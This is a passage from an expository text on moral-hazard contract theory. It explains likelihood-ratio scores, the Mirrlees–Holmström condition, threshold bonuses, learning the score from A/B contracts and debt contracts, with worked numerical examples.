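| Utility averaged at D | 0.642 | 3.854 | 4.128 | 1.018 | 11.395 |
| Utilities moved toward 3 | 0.685 | 3.839 | 4.108 | 1.000 | 11.310 |
| Cheapest contract | 0.692 | 3.769 | 4.154 | 1.000 | 11.308 |

Reordering the payments and then adjusting them achieves nearly all of the possible saving, but does not quite produce the cheapest contract. The principal needs the Mirrlees–Holmström condition to find that contract, because it gives the exact payment at each score. The rearrangement applies to every contract that meets the constraints, whether or not an optimal one exists. It also shows that the same payments cost the same in any order but provide the most incentive when the largest go with the highest scores.

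According to Kadan and Swinkels, *Existence and monotonicity of solutions to moral hazard problems* (Carlier and Dana, 2006) uses a more general rearrangement argument to prove that an optimal contract exists. Its "supermodular" version of the inequality replaces the product v·s with any function in which a larger payment is worth relatively more at a higher outcome. A risk-averse principal's utility from output minus pay is such a function, because paying more bothers her less when output is high. If the score rises with output, reordering the payments therefore improves her risk sharing as well as the agent's incentive.

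Reordering payments also keeps them within limits that rise with the score. If no payment exceeds such a cap, the median payment cannot exceed the median cap, and the same is true at every other quantile. Moving utilities toward their average could break a rising limit, but the principal can skip that step if the incentive constraint is an inequality. In the model of Kadan and Swinkels, floors and caps may rise with output, and the cheapest contract follows the condition except where a floor or cap binds. But a cap that falls as the score rises can force pay to fall too.

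Reordering the payments preserves their distribution only under the intended action, a*. Like averaging over the score, it can therefore change what the agent would get from an action far from a*.

### Where pay rises and where it is flat

For a strictly risk-averse agent, 1/u′(w) is strictly increasing in pay, so pay strictly rises with the score wherever no limit binds. With a floor, pay is flat up to the score

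s₀ = [1/u′(w_min) − λ]/μ

and rises from there. In the example s₀ is −1.3, below the lowest possible score of −1, so the principal never pays the floor of zero. If the contract that would be cheapest without a floor sometimes pays less than the floor allows, the new contract pays exactly the floor over a whole range of low outcomes, as Kadan and Swinkels show.

The flat stretch is longest when the participation constraint does not bind. The agent then gets more than his outside utility, λ is zero, and s₀ cannot be negative. Extra pay at a negative score weakens the agent's incentive, so the principal would offer it only to persuade him to take the job. If the agent's outside utility in the example were 1 instead of 2, the cheapest contract would pay nothing after A and B, 6.25 after C and 14.06 after D, at an expected cost of 7.5. The agent's utility after the cost of effort would be 1.25,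 which is more than his outside utility. Georgiadis and Szentes find the same shape in their monitoring model, which omits the participation constraint. Pay stays at the floor up to a positive score, then strictly increases with the score.

Kadan and Swinkels apply this to managers who would stay in their jobs without any performance pay. A firm should pay them nothing extra when the share price is below the level at which the score is zero. They argue that for a large, healthy company such as Procter & Gamble, that level is unlikely to be far below the current price, because a little more managerial effort barely changes the chance that the price halves. Options, which pay only above a set price, therefore suit such managers better than shares, which are worth something at any price. The argument is weaker for a firm close to bankruptcy, where effort may matter most at low prices.

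A cap on pay makes pay flat across the highest scores. If the principal in the original example could pay no more than 16, only one contract would meet all the constraints. It would pay 16 after C or D and 0.444 after A or B, at an expected cost of 11.333.

If the agent is risk-neutral, 1/u′(w) is constant and the condition no longer determines pay between the floor and the cap. Pointwise minimization then sets pay at the floor when λ + μ·s is below that constant and at the cap when it is above. Reordering still works, but moving utilities toward their average no longer saves money.

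Pay can also be flat over many outcomes because they all have the same score. Holmström uses this to explain deductibles in accident insurance. Suppose a driver's care affects the probability of an accident, p(a), but not how much damage an accident does. The score is then −p′(a*)/(1 − p(a*)) if there is no accident and p′(a*)/p(a*) after any accident. Since care lowers p, the first score is positive and the second is negative. A risk-neutral insurer should leave the driver equally well off after every accident, and worse off than if he had none. It can do this by covering the whole loss minus a fixed deductible.

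### Pay that rises with the score and falls with output

Neither proof uses the amount of output, because the action determines average output, and a risk-neutral principal cares only about that average. Suppose that output in the original example is 0 units after A, 10 after B, 20 after D and 30 after C.

| Output | Outcome | Score | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | −1 | 0.479 |
| 10 | B | −1 | 0.479 |
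| 20 | D | 1/2 | 17.254 |
| 30 | C | 1/3 | 14.207 |

Pay never falls as the score rises, but it drops by about 3 when output rises from 20 to 30. Working doubles the probability of 20 units, from 0.2 to 0.4, but raises the probability of 30 units only from 0.2 to 0.3. The largest output is therefore weaker evidence of work than 20 units, although it is better for the principal. If each unit earns her 2, work raises her expected revenue by 10, from 28 to 38. Expected pay rises by only 7.308, from the flat wage of 4 she would offer an agent who shirks to 11.308.

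An agent who could discard output would throw away 10 of the 30 units. The cheapest contract in which pay never falls as output rises pays 16 for either 20 or 30 units and 0.444 otherwise, the same as under the cap of 16. Expected pay is 11.333, less than 0.03 higher than without this requirement. Stole notes that when many agents can trade output among themselves, they would exploit any bend in the pay schedule, so only linear pay is feasible.

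The score can also fall at high output when the distribution of luck has fat tails. Azevedo and Wolff consider Student's t distribution, which looks like a normal distribution but makes extreme values more likely. With d degrees of freedom and scale σ, the score is

s(y) = (d + 1)(y − a*) / [dσ² + (y − a*)²].

The score rises until output y exceeds a* by σ√d, then falls back toward zero, because an extremely high output is more likely to reflect luck than a little extra effort. In one example, σ is $20,000 and d is 1.15, so the score peaks when output is about $21,000 above a*. In the relaxed problem, pay would peak at the same output. But with this distribution, the relaxed solution often fails to deter larger deviations.

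MLRP rules out such reversals in the relaxed problem. Rogerson shows that MLRP and a convexity condition on the distribution of output together rule them out in the original problem too, because they make the first-order approach valid. If a larger deviation binds, MLRP alone may not be enough. Ke and Ryan cite a counterexample by Grossman and Hart with finitely many outcomes, but prove that with a continuum of outcomes and some technical conditions, pay under an optimal contract still never falls as output rises.

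## Computing the score from one or several measurements

To apply these results, the principal needs a formula for the score. She specifies f(x|a), the probability of the data at each action, takes its logarithm, differentiates with respect to a, and sets a equal to the intended action a*. Differentiating removes any terms in the logarithm that do not depend on a.

Suppose output follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean a and known variance σ². The log-density is −(x − a)²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and its derivative at a* is

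s(x) = (x − a*)/σ².

The same steps work for other distributions. The Poisson distribution describes counts, such as weekly sales, the Bernoulli describes a single success (x = 1) or failure (x = 0), and the exponential describes waiting times. Holmström uses the exponential distribution for a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down.

| Data | Terms of the log-likelihood that contain a | Derivative | Score at a* |
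|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean a | −(x − a)²/(2σ²) | (x − a)/σ² | (x − a*)/σ² |
| Poisson, mean a | x·log a − a | x/a − 1 | (x − a*)/a* |
| Bernoulli, success probability a | x·log a + (1 − x)·log(1 − a) | x/a − (1 − x)/(1 − a) | (x − a*)/[a*(1 − a*)] |
| Exponential, mean a | −log a − x/a | x/a² − 1/a | (x − a*)/a*² |

Each score is the actual result minus the expected result, divided by the variance. If a salesperson who takes the intended action averages four sales a week, a week with six sales has a score of 0.5 and a week with none has a score of −1. If a task succeeds nine times in ten under the intended action, success has a score of about 1.1 and failure a score of −10.

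Changing the units of effort, for example from expected output to hours, multiplies every score by the same positive factor. The ranking of the data stays the same, and so does the cheapest contract, because μ adjusts to offset the factor.

### Why a single statistic is often enough

These four distributions belong to the one-parameter exponential family, whose members have the form

f(x|a) = h(x)·exp[η(a)·T(x) − ψ(a)].

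The action and the data appear together only in the product η(a)·T(x). Differentiating the logarithm therefore leaves T(x) intact and gives a score that is linear in it:

s(x) = η′(a*)·T(x) − ψ′(a*).

To interpret the slope, let M(a) be the average of T when the action is a. Differentiating this average at a* gives M′(a*) = E[T(x)·s(x) | a*], which is the covariance between T and the score. For a score linear in T, this covariance is η′(a*) times the variance of T. The score is therefore

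s(x) = M′(a*)·[T(x) − M(a*)]/Var(T).

M′(a*) is the statistic's sensitivity to effort, and 1/Var(T) is its precision. Banker and Datar (1989) weight signals by these two properties in *Sensitivity, Precision, and Linear Aggregation of Signals for Performance Evaluation*.

The statistic T can be a function of output, such as its logarithm. If the logarithm of output x is normal with mean a and variance σ², the score is (log x − a*)/σ². Doubling output then adds the same amount to the score at any starting level.

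In this family, T is also sufficient for every action. If η′(a*) is not zero, T can be computed from the score, so the score is sufficient for every action, not just for those near a*.

The score of several independent observations is the sum of their individual scores, because their joint probability is a product and its logarithm is a sum. For n independent normal readings with mean a and variance σ², the score at a* is n(x̄ − a*)/σ², where x̄ is their average. The principal can therefore keep the average and discard the individual readings. If two observations x and y are dependent, she adds the score of x to the score of y given x, which she computes from the conditional distribution f(y|x, a).

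### Weighting several measurements

Suppose two independent measurements are x ~ N(a, 4) and y ~ N(a/2, 1/4), where the second number is the variance. An extra unit of effort raises the average of x by 1 but that of y by only 1/2. Adding their scores gives

s(x, y) = 0.25(x − a*) + 2(y − a*/2).

The less sensitive measurement, y, gets eight times as much weight per unit because its variance is sixteen times smaller. This ratio depends partly on the units, so it also helps to express each deviation in standard deviations, which are 2 for x and 1/2 for y. If x is two standard deviations above its mean and y is one below its mean, the total score is zero.

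With correlated measurements, the principal also has to account for luck that affects more than one of them. Let x be a list of jointly normal measurements with means m(a) and covariance matrix Σ, which does not depend on effort. The part of the log-density that contains a is

−½·(x − m(a))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m(a)).

Differentiating gives

s(x) = m′(a*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m(a*)).

The weights are Σ⁻¹m′(a*), the inverse covariance matrix times the list of sensitivities. If the measurements are independent, each measurement's weight is its sensitivity divided by its variance.

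Consider a worker whose output x has mean a and a peer whose output y has a known mean b. Each output has variance 2, and their covariance is 1, perhaps because they sell in the same town. The worker's effort does not affect the peer's output, so the sensitivities are 1 and 0. The inverse covariance matrix has rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3), which gives

s(x, y) = (2/3)(x − a*) − (1/3)(y − b).

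With the worker's own output fixed, his pay falls as the peer's output rises. When the peer's output is 1 higher than expected, the best forecast of the worker's own luck rises by 1/2. The score subtracts this forecast from the worker's result and divides the remainder by 3/2, the variance of the luck that the forecast leaves unexplained. If their luck were independent, the peer's output would get no weight. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, therefore concludes that competition between agents is valuable only for extracting information.

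With more peers, the principal can estimate the shared luck better. Suppose half the variance of each person's output comes from luck common to everyone and half from individual luck. With n peers, the weight on the worker's output is (n + 1)/(n + 2) and the weight on the peers' average is −n/(n + 2). For ten peers, these are about 0.92 and −0.83. As the number of peers grows, the score approaches the worker's deviation from his expected output minus the peers' average deviation from theirs.

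A measurement can get a negative weight even if effort raises it. Suppose y is a second measurement of the worker's own performance, with mean k·a and the same variances and covariance as before. The weights on x and y are then (2 − k)/3 and (2k − 1)/3. If k is 1, both weights are 1/3. If k is 1/2, y gets no weight because, given x, its distribution does not depend on effort. If k is below 1/2, a high y mainly reflects good luck, so it counts against the worker.

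If the means are linear in effort, the score puts the same relative weights on the measurements as the generalized-least-squares estimate of effort. Dividing the score by m′ᵀΣ⁻¹m′ gives that estimate minus a*. *Aggregation and Measurement Errors in Performance Evaluation* (2004) describes this estimator as the best proxy for the hidden action when contracts are linear, utility is exponential and noise is normal.

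Holmström warns that comparison with peers may also lead colleagues to cooperate less or collude. He advises against removing the whole effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay, because this would distort their investment decisions.

### When a larger result is weaker evidence

If output x is effort plus noise with density h, the score is minus the slope of log h at x − a*. The score rises everywhere only if log h is concave, meaning that its slope never increases. The normal distribution meets this condition, but Student's t does not, because its log density flattens in the tails. By Azevedo and Wolff's formula, the score for Student's t with d degrees of freedom peaks when output is √d scale units above a*.

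The table compares the t score, with d = 3 and a scale of 1, to the score of a normal distribution with the same variance of 3.

| Output minus a* | Student's t score | Normal score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 1.73 | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 3.33 |

Under the t distribution, a result 3 above a* is no better evidence of effort than a result 1 above it. If two independent readings are 2 above a* and 20 below it, their average is 9 below a*, but their scores add up to about 1.14 − 0.20 = 0.94. The principal should still treat the pair as good news about effort, because the very bad reading is probably bad luck.

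When the noise density has two humps, the score can also decrease as output rises from one hump to the other. Holmström suggests thinking of the humps as good and bad times. Suppose the two are equally likely, luck adds an average of 0 in bad times and 10 in good times, and output has a standard deviation of 1 in each. Output of a* + 2 has a score of about 2 because it is a strong result for bad times. Output of a* + 9 has a score of about −1 because it almost certainly comes from good times and is slightly below average for them.

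Effort may also make results more consistent. If output is normal with mean a and variance v(a), the score is

(x − a*)/v + (v′/2v)·[(x − a*)²/v − 1],

with v and v′ taken at a*. For v = 1 and v′ = −1/2, the score rises until output is 2 above a*, then falls. The agent's work makes very high results rarer as well as very low ones.

### Results that rule out the intended action

The procedure fails if some data can occur only when the agent shirks. With two actions the failure is obvious, because f(x|work) is zero and r(x) is minus infinity for such data. With continuous effort it may be harder to see. In the earlier example, output is spread evenly between a and a + 1. The density is 1 throughout that range, so the derivative of its logarithm is zero, and the score does not reflect the evidence of shirking that output below a* provides.

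Two checks expose the problem. The average score under a* should be zero, and the covariance between output and the score should equal the rate at which effort raises average output. The uniform example passes the first check but fails the second, because the covariance is zero while average output rises one for one with effort. If output is instead a plus an exponential waiting time with mean 1, the formula gives a score of 1 for every possible result, so the average score is 1 and the first check fails.

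The principal should handle impossible results separately, by paying the floor when one occurs. In the uniform example, reducing effort by a small δ produces such a result with probability δ. A flat wage for results above a* therefore deters small deviations if it gives the agent at least c′(a*) more utility than the floor does. If the floor is too high to create that gap, she needs other incentives as well.

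With a normal distribution, very low results are possible but so rare under a* that their scores have no lower limit. For low enough output, λ + μ·s is then negative and cannot equal 1/u′(w), which is always positive. Holmström explains that this contradiction underlies Mirrlees's result on unlimited penalties, and that a floor on pay removes it. In the repairman example, the score never falls below −1/a*, and Holmström could solve for the contract without limits on pay.

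### The cost of using the wrong distribution

If the principal computes the score assuming normal noise with variance 3, but the noise has the t distribution in the table, she will see extreme results far more often than she expects. Deviations larger than 10 have a probability of about 1 in 500 under the t distribution, but less than 1 in 100 million under the normal.

Suppose the agent's utility from pay is √w and the floor is low enough to ignore. The principal then makes this utility linear in output. The agent's incentive is still correct, because his expected utility from pay depends only on average output, which the principal models correctly. But he bears more risk than necessary. Compensating him for this risk costs 3c′(a*)², whereas a contract that used the t score would meet the local constraint for half as much.

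A principal who distrusts her whole model of the noise can rely on averages alone. Dütting and colleagues turn to linear contracts partly because optimal contracts can be "opaque and brittle". In *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, Zuo (2026) considers a risk-neutral agent and a principal who knows the average result of each action but not the distribution of results. In this setting, for any contract, some linear contract gives the principal at least as high a worst-case payoff.

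The argument is simple for a single measurement between zero and a maximum. One distribution consistent with the averages produces only these two extremes. Under it, the agent cares only about pay at zero and at the maximum, so a straight line between those two payments gives the principal the same payoff as the original contract. Expected pay along the line depends only on the average, so the principal gets that payoff under every other distribution consistent with the averages. The original contract's worst case can be no better. Zuo proves the result for several tasks, where the possible distributions are much harder to enumerate.

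If the agent is risk-averse, making his utility from pay linear in the measurement keeps his incentive independent of the noise distribution, but the principal's expected cost still depends on that distribution.

### Learning the score from two contracts

Past results under one contract do not reveal the score. They can show how often each result occurs at a*, but not how those frequencies would change with effort. Georgiadis and Powell (2022), in *A/B Contracts*, propose that a firm randomly assign its workers to the existing contract, A, or a test contract, B. If effort is measured by average output, comparing the two groups gives

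f_a(x) ≈ [f_B(x) − f_A(x)]/(a_B − a_A).

Dividing by f_A(x) gives the score at the existing level of effort. The formula is exact if the probability of each result is linear in effort.

In the four-outcome example, the firm could compare workers on a flat wage, who shirk, with workers on a contract that makes them work. The ratio of each outcome's frequencies in the two groups estimates r directly, but the estimate is noisy. D has a higher score than C, yet with 100 workers in each group, the firm would rank C above D about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 in each group, it would do so about 1 percent of the time.

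Georgiadis and Powell also use the test to predict effort under untried contracts. Under their assumptions, a contract affects effort only through the covariance between the score and the agent's utility from pay. The test shows how effort responds to this covariance, so the principal can compute the covariance for a new contract and predict the agent's effort. To do this, she must already know how the agent values money.

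Georgiadis and Powell applied the method to an experiment by Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope, in which online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes. Some earned a fixed amount per point and others a bonus for reaching 2,000 points. When both contracts in a test were of the same type, predictions of average performance under other contracts were off by 1.59 percent on average. Georgiadis and Powell then estimated a fuller model from all the treatments. Judged against that model, contracts designed from a single test achieved about 68 percent of the available increase in profit. About two-fifths of the shortfall came from aiming for too little effort, and the rest from paying too much for the effort obtained.

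The estimates were least reliable when a test paired a piece rate with a bonus. Errors in these tests reached 10.7 percent, compared with 3.3 percent when both contracts were of the same type. Workers on the bonus contract adjusted their effort as they went, so their results bunched just above 2,000 points. In one such pair, average performance was almost the same (2,175 and 2,188 points), so the formula divided large differences between the distributions by a very small difference in effort. A firm should therefore look for bunching and choose test contracts that are similar in form but produce clearly different average output.

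The method assumes unlimited data and workers who respond only to their own current contract. Workers may hold back effort if they know the firm will use the results to set future pay, and some may resent colleagues' better terms. Georgiadis and Powell suggest pooling results from many workers to reduce the first problem and assigning whole teams to the same contract to reduce the second.

A firm with limited data may prefer to choose only among linear contracts. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts* (2026) proves that, with on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² samples, the linear contract that performs best in the sample comes within ε of the best linear contract with probability 1 − δ. Halving ε therefore takes four times as many samples. Apart from a constant factor, the firm needs no more samples than it would to evaluate one fixed contract equally accurately.

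### A score computed at the wrong action

If the principal misjudges the agent's cost of effort, the agent may choose an action other than the one at which she computed the score. For a single normal or Poisson measurement x, this does not change how the score ranks the data, because the score rises with x at any intended action. But with Student's t, the score peaks at the wrong value of x, and with several measurements, the score may give them the wrong weights.

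For example, let x and y be independent normal measurements with variance 1 and means a and a²/2. The score weights x and y equally at a = 1, but it weights y twice as heavily as x at a = 2. If the principal computes the score at a = 1 and agents choose a = 2, the average score will be 2.5 instead of zero.

A nonzero average score over many agents therefore warns the principal that they may be choosing an action other than the one she intended, though a good or bad year for everyone can also produce a nonzero average. Comparing several years or using outside data on business conditions can help her distinguish these explanations. If agents are choosing another action, she should correct her estimate of their costs and redesign the contract. Recomputing the score at the action they chose would give her the right score for that action, which may not be the one she wants.

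### Data that the agent can manipulate

Computing the score requires assuming that only effort and luck affect the data, but employees may also manipulate them. Holmström describes how managers at the bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. Salespeople with a monthly target may delay sales until the next month once they have met the target or can no longer meet it. Signs of manipulation include results bunched just above a target and a measure that grows while the value it should represent does not.

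Reestimating the score from manipulated data would not solve the problem, because the agent now has two actions. Suppose he can raise the number of new accounts either by finding customers or by opening fake accounts. If both have the same effect on the count, any pay based only on the count rewards them equally. The principal can get the intended effort without fakes only if opening a first fake account would be at least as burdensome for the agent as finding one more customer.

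Another measurement can distinguish finding customers from opening fake accounts. Suppose finding customers also raises deposits but opening fake accounts does not, and the noise in the two measurements is independent. If the marginal cost of finding customers is 1 and that of opening fake accounts is 0.4, the account count can supply at most 0.4 of the incentive without making fake accounts worth opening. Deposits must supply at least 0.6, even if they are much noisier and the ordinary score would give them less weight.

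## Choosing the pay schedule

Once the principal has the score, she must decide how much to pay at each value of it. For a risk-averse agent, the Mirrlees–Holmström condition, 1/u′(w) = λ + μ·s, gives the answer. Solving it for w gives

w = L(λ + μ·s),

where L is the inverse of 1/u′. Azevedo and Wolff call L the wage link function. Its input is the price of one more unit of utility, and its output is the payment at which another unit costs exactly that much. If the result is below the floor, the principal pays the floor. If the agent has other wealth w₀, the formula gives his total wealth, and the principal pays the difference.

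### Wage formulas by utility function

L(z) is the wage w that solves 1/u′(w) = z. With logarithmic utility, u′(w) = 1/w, so 1/u′(w) = w and L(z) = z.

Economists often use two other forms. Under constant relative risk aversion, the agent's attitude to a gamble over a fixed percentage of his wealth does not change as he gets richer. Under constant absolute risk aversion, the same is true of a gamble over a fixed dollar amount.

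| Utility u(w) | 1/u′(w) | L(z) | Pay as the score rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| log w | w | z | Rises in a straight line |
| w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), relative risk aversion γ | w^γ | z^(1/γ) | Rises faster and faster if γ < 1, more and more slowly if γ > 1 |
| −exp(−αw)/α, absolute risk aversion α | exp(αw) | (log z)/α | Rises more and more slowly |

With log utility, the price of another unit of utility is proportional to pay, so equal steps in the score bring equal raises. With γ = 2, the price grows with the square of pay, so equal steps bring ever smaller raises. The agent in the four-outcome example has u(w) = √w, so γ = 1/2. His marginal utility is 1/(2√w), so z = 2√w and L(z) = z²/4.

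Log utility gives an especially simple schedule when the score is linear in a statistic of the data, as it is for normal, Poisson, exponential, binomial and gamma distributions. If output x is normal, the floor is zero and the agent has other wealth w₀, the formula becomes

w(x) = max{0, λ − w₀ + (μ/σ²)·(x − a*)}.

Pay is zero until output reaches a* + σ²(w₀ − λ)/μ, then rises by μ/σ² per unit of output. The agent in effect holds μ/σ² options on output, with that threshold as the strike price.

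With normal output the schedule always has this kink, because the score has no lower limit, though the kink may lie at outputs that almost never occur. A Poisson score cannot fall below −1, so if λ − μ is at least w₀, the floor never binds and the agent gets a salary plus a constant commission on every sale. The shape of the schedule depends on both the utility function and the distribution of output. With √w utility and normal output, pay above the floor is quadratic in output. With log utility and Student's t output, pay above the floor rises and then falls as output increases.

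### Solving for the two multipliers

The incentive and participation constraints determine μ and λ. As before, each λ has a μ that provides just enough incentive. The principal starts with λ = 0 and raises it only if the agent would otherwise get less than his outside utility.

Take the four-outcome example with a floor of zero and an outside utility of 0. At λ = 0, the formula gives the agent no utility from pay after A and B, μ/6 after C and μ/4 after D. The incentive constraint is

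0.1·(μ/6) + 0.2·(μ/4) = 1,

so μ = 15. The agent's utility from pay is 2.5 after C and 3.75 after D. This is the same contract as for the earlier outside utility of 1, with payments of 6.25 and 14.06 and an expected cost of 7.5. Because it leaves the agent with 1.25 after the cost of effort, λ stays at zero.

If the principal could observe effort, she would pay a flat 1, which is 6.5 less. The agent's average utility from pay is 2.25, which would cost her 5.06 to provide without risk. So 4.06 of the extra 6.5 is a gain to the agent that she can't take back because of the floor, and the other 2.44 compensates him for risk.

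| Outside utility | λ | μ | Pay after A or B | Pay after C | Pay after D | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.25 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 6.25 | 14.06 | 7.5 |
| 1.3 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 12.25 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.62 | 0.48 | 14.21 | 17.25 | 11.31 |

When the agent's outside utility rises from 1.25 to 1.3, his pay after D falls. The principal has to give him more utility, and the cheapest way is to pay more after C, where his pay is lower. Jewitt and colleagues find this pattern more generally when the floor binds over a long range of outcomes. Loosely, a manager with slightly better outside prospects gets fewer options with a lower strike price.

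A higher floor has the opposite effect if the participation constraint binds. Jewitt and colleagues give the example of a retail chain that pays the minimum wage plus a percentage of sales above a threshold. If the chain pays only just enough to keep its staff, a small rise in the minimum wage leads it to raise both the threshold and the percentage. If staff would stay even for less, the rise increases their pay at every level of sales. Both results assume that the chain wants the same effort from its staff as before.

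Azevedo and Wolff find the two multipliers together by solving the dual problem. For any trial values of λ ≥ 0 and μ, they minimize E[h(v) − (λ + μ·s)·v] over utilities at or above the floor, then add λ·(Ū + c(a*)) + μ·c′(a*). The total never exceeds the lowest possible expected pay, and equals it at the correct multipliers. Its slope in λ is the amount by which the agent's expected utility falls short of what he requires, and its slope in μ is the shortfall in his incentive. A computer can therefore maximize the total by raising whichever multiplier has a shortfall.

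In the example with outside utility 2, the total is

3λ + μ − λ²/4 − (13/120)·μ²,

provided λ ≥ μ, so that the floor does not bind. A guess of λ = μ = 5 gives 11.04, so the principal already knows that no contract can cost less than that. The peak is 11.31, at λ = 6 and μ = 60/13.

She could instead use a general-purpose solver to choose pay separately for each outcome. Azevedo and Wolff tried this with 201 outcomes and 200 possible actions. The expected cost was almost the same as with their own method, but pay was erratic at the extreme outcomes, which are too rare to affect the cost much.

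### Risk-neutral agents and threshold bonuses

For a risk-neutral agent, the formula does not determine pay between the floor and the cap. However, each dollar of expected pay that the principal places on an outcome with score r adds r units of incentive, so the score can be used directly.

Suppose the agent in the example has u(w) = w and an outside utility of 0, and pay cannot fall below zero. Each dollar of expected pay adds 1/2 a unit of incentive if paid after D and 1/3 if paid after C, but reduces the incentive if paid after A or B. The principal therefore pays only after D. Providing one unit of incentive requires a payment of 5, which has an expected cost of 2.

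If she can pay no more than 4, the payment at D provides only 0.8 of the incentive. She has to provide the other 0.2 by paying 2 at C, which raises her expected cost to 2.2.

This solves a well-known problem in statistics. Suppose a test must have a given probability of passing someone who works, and should pass someone who shirks as rarely as possible. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test passes the data with the highest f(x|work)/f(x|shirk), and the score r ranks the data in the same order. If pay lies between zero and a cap M, then w(x)/M can be treated as the probability that data x pass. Expected pay when the agent works is M times the worker's chance of passing, and the agent's incentive is M times the difference between the worker's chance and the shirker's. For a given expected pay, the principal therefore wants the shirker to pass as rarely as possible.

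With payments capped at 4, the principal always pays 4 after D and pays 4 half the time after C. A worker is paid with probability 0.55 and a shirker with probability 0.3, so the expected cost of employing a worker is 4 × 0.55 = 2.2 and the incentive to work is 4 × (0.55 − 0.3) = 1. When the data vary continuously, the principal rarely needs a partial payment like the one at C, and the contract pays a fixed bonus when the score is above a threshold.

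*Midterm Review* proves its threshold result in this way. In its model, output is normally distributed with variance equal to the length of the period. Mean output also equals that length if the agent works, and is zero if he shirks. For a period of length 1, the likelihood ratio of shirking to work is exp(1/2 − y), which falls as output y rises. If effort costs 0.5, no contract can make the agent work when pay is capped below about 1.31. With a higher cap, the principal sets the highest threshold that still makes him work.

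| Cap on pay | Output needed for the bonus | Worker's chance of the bonus | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 32% | 0.64 |
| 10 | 2.60 | 5.5% | 0.55 |
| 100 | 3.56 | 0.5% | 0.52 |

*Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (Jeong, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies the lemma to agents who control a physical system, such as a power plant that helps keep a grid's frequency stable. The agent chooses between a low-effort and a high-effort way to control the system, and the principal sees only a series of noisy measurements. She pays the higher of two amounts when the likelihood ratio of the whole series passes a cutoff. With normally distributed noise, Jeong and colleagues can calculate the error rates of this cutoff test exactly, and they find the best contract by searching over a few numbers.

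Their agent is risk-averse, however, and they assume two levels of pay because such contracts are easy to understand. The lemma determines which data should earn the bonus, but it does not show that a single bonus is best. In the four-outcome example with u(w) = √w and outside utility 0, the cheapest single bonus pays 11.11 after either C or D and costs 7.78 on average, compared with 7.5 when pay can differ between C and D.

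### When no cheapest contract exists

In the *Midterm Review* example, expected pay falls toward 0.5, the cost of effort, as the cap rises, but never reaches it. Without a cap, the principal could always lower expected pay by offering a larger and rarer bonus, so there would be no cheapest contract. The four-outcome example does not have this problem because no outcome is better evidence than D, and D is not rare.

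A cap on pay restores an optimum when the agent is risk-neutral, but is often unnecessary when he is risk-averse. If his marginal utility falls toward zero as pay rises, a huge prize gives him little utility per dollar. Azevedo and Wolff prove that in that case the relaxed problem has a solution even when the score has no upper limit, given a pay floor that keeps utility finite and some technical conditions.

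Mild risk aversion may not be enough if the principal can also design the measurements. In Georgiadis and Szentes's costly-monitoring model, if the agent's relative risk aversion is constant and below 1/2, the principal can use very large, rare bonuses to bring her cost as close as she likes to what it would be if effort were observable.

Mirrlees's rare, harsh punishments apply at the other end of the distribution. The principal must impose an expected utility loss equal to c′(a*) divided by the absolute value of the average score below the punishment cutoff. If output is normal, that average is −2.37/σ for a cutoff two standard deviations below a* and −4.23/σ for a cutoff four standard deviations below. The expected loss therefore shrinks toward zero as the cutoff falls, unless the agent's utility has a lower bound.

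A lower limit on the score does not always guarantee that an optimal contract exists. Swinkels and Moroni (2014) show in *Existence and Non-Existence in the Moral Hazard Problem* that for any utility function that falls to minus infinity at a finite level of wealth, as log w does at zero, there are effort costs for which no optimal contract exists.

Suppose, for instance, that the score is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, utility is log w, and the principal may pay any positive wage. Pay of λ + μ·s must stay positive at every score, so μ cannot exceed λ. This formula can therefore provide an incentive of at most 1/2, the average of s·log(1 + s). If c′(a*) is 1, that is only half the incentive needed. The principal can provide the rest by cutting pay almost to zero for scores just above −1. Narrowing this range lowers her cost, and she can always narrow it further, so no optimal contract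 exists.

A positive floor on pay would help here, as would other wealth that the agent keeps whatever happens. A floor of zero would not, because the utility of zero is minus infinity. Swinkels and Moroni prove that an optimum always exists in their setting if utility has a finite lower bound. Grossman and Hart showed that with a finite number of outcomes, an optimum exists even without such a bound, because no outcome can be arbitrarily rare.

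### Pay that must rise with output

A threshold bonus gives both parties a reason to manipulate output. Suppose A, B, C and D bring the principal 0, 4, 8 and 12, and she pays the risk-neutral agent 5 after D and nothing otherwise. An agent who has produced 8 could borrow 4, report 12, collect the 5, repay the loan and keep 1. The principal keeps 7 when output is 12 but 8 when it is 8, so she would gain by destroying 4 of the 12.

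In a model of lending, Innes (1990) excluded both possibilities by requiring that neither side's share fall as output rises. The agent's pay can then rise by at most a dollar for each extra dollar of output. In the example, the agent can earn at most 4 more after D than after C. The cheapest contract pays 0.67 after C and 4.67 after D, at an expected cost of 2.07 instead of 2. This is a debt contract, because the principal takes the first 7.33 of output and the agent keeps the rest. Innes proved that debt is optimal when both sides are risk-neutral, the agent has limited liability and higher output is better evidence of effort.

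*The Form of Incentive Contracts* (Poblete and Spulber, 2011) extends the result using the critical ratio. If pay may not fall as output rises, the principal cannot reward one level of output alone, because an extra dollar at output x also adds a dollar at every higher output. The critical ratio is the incentive from this change divided by its expected cost, and it equals the average score of all outputs above x.

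The slope of pay should therefore be zero where the ratio is low and one where it is high. If the ratio rises with output, the agent gets nothing up to some point and every dollar beyond that, as under a debt contract. If the ratio falls, he gets every dollar up to a cap. If it is constant, a linear share does as well as any other schedule. In the four-outcome example, the average score is 3/7 for outputs of C or above and 1/2 for D. The principal therefore uses the full permitted step of 4 at D before she adds anything at C.

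The critical ratio can rise with output even when the score does not. In the earlier example from Stole, the scores from lowest to highest output are −0.25, −3 and 0.8. The average score at or above each output level rises from 0 to 0.17 to 0.8, so debt is still the best contract even though MLRP fails.

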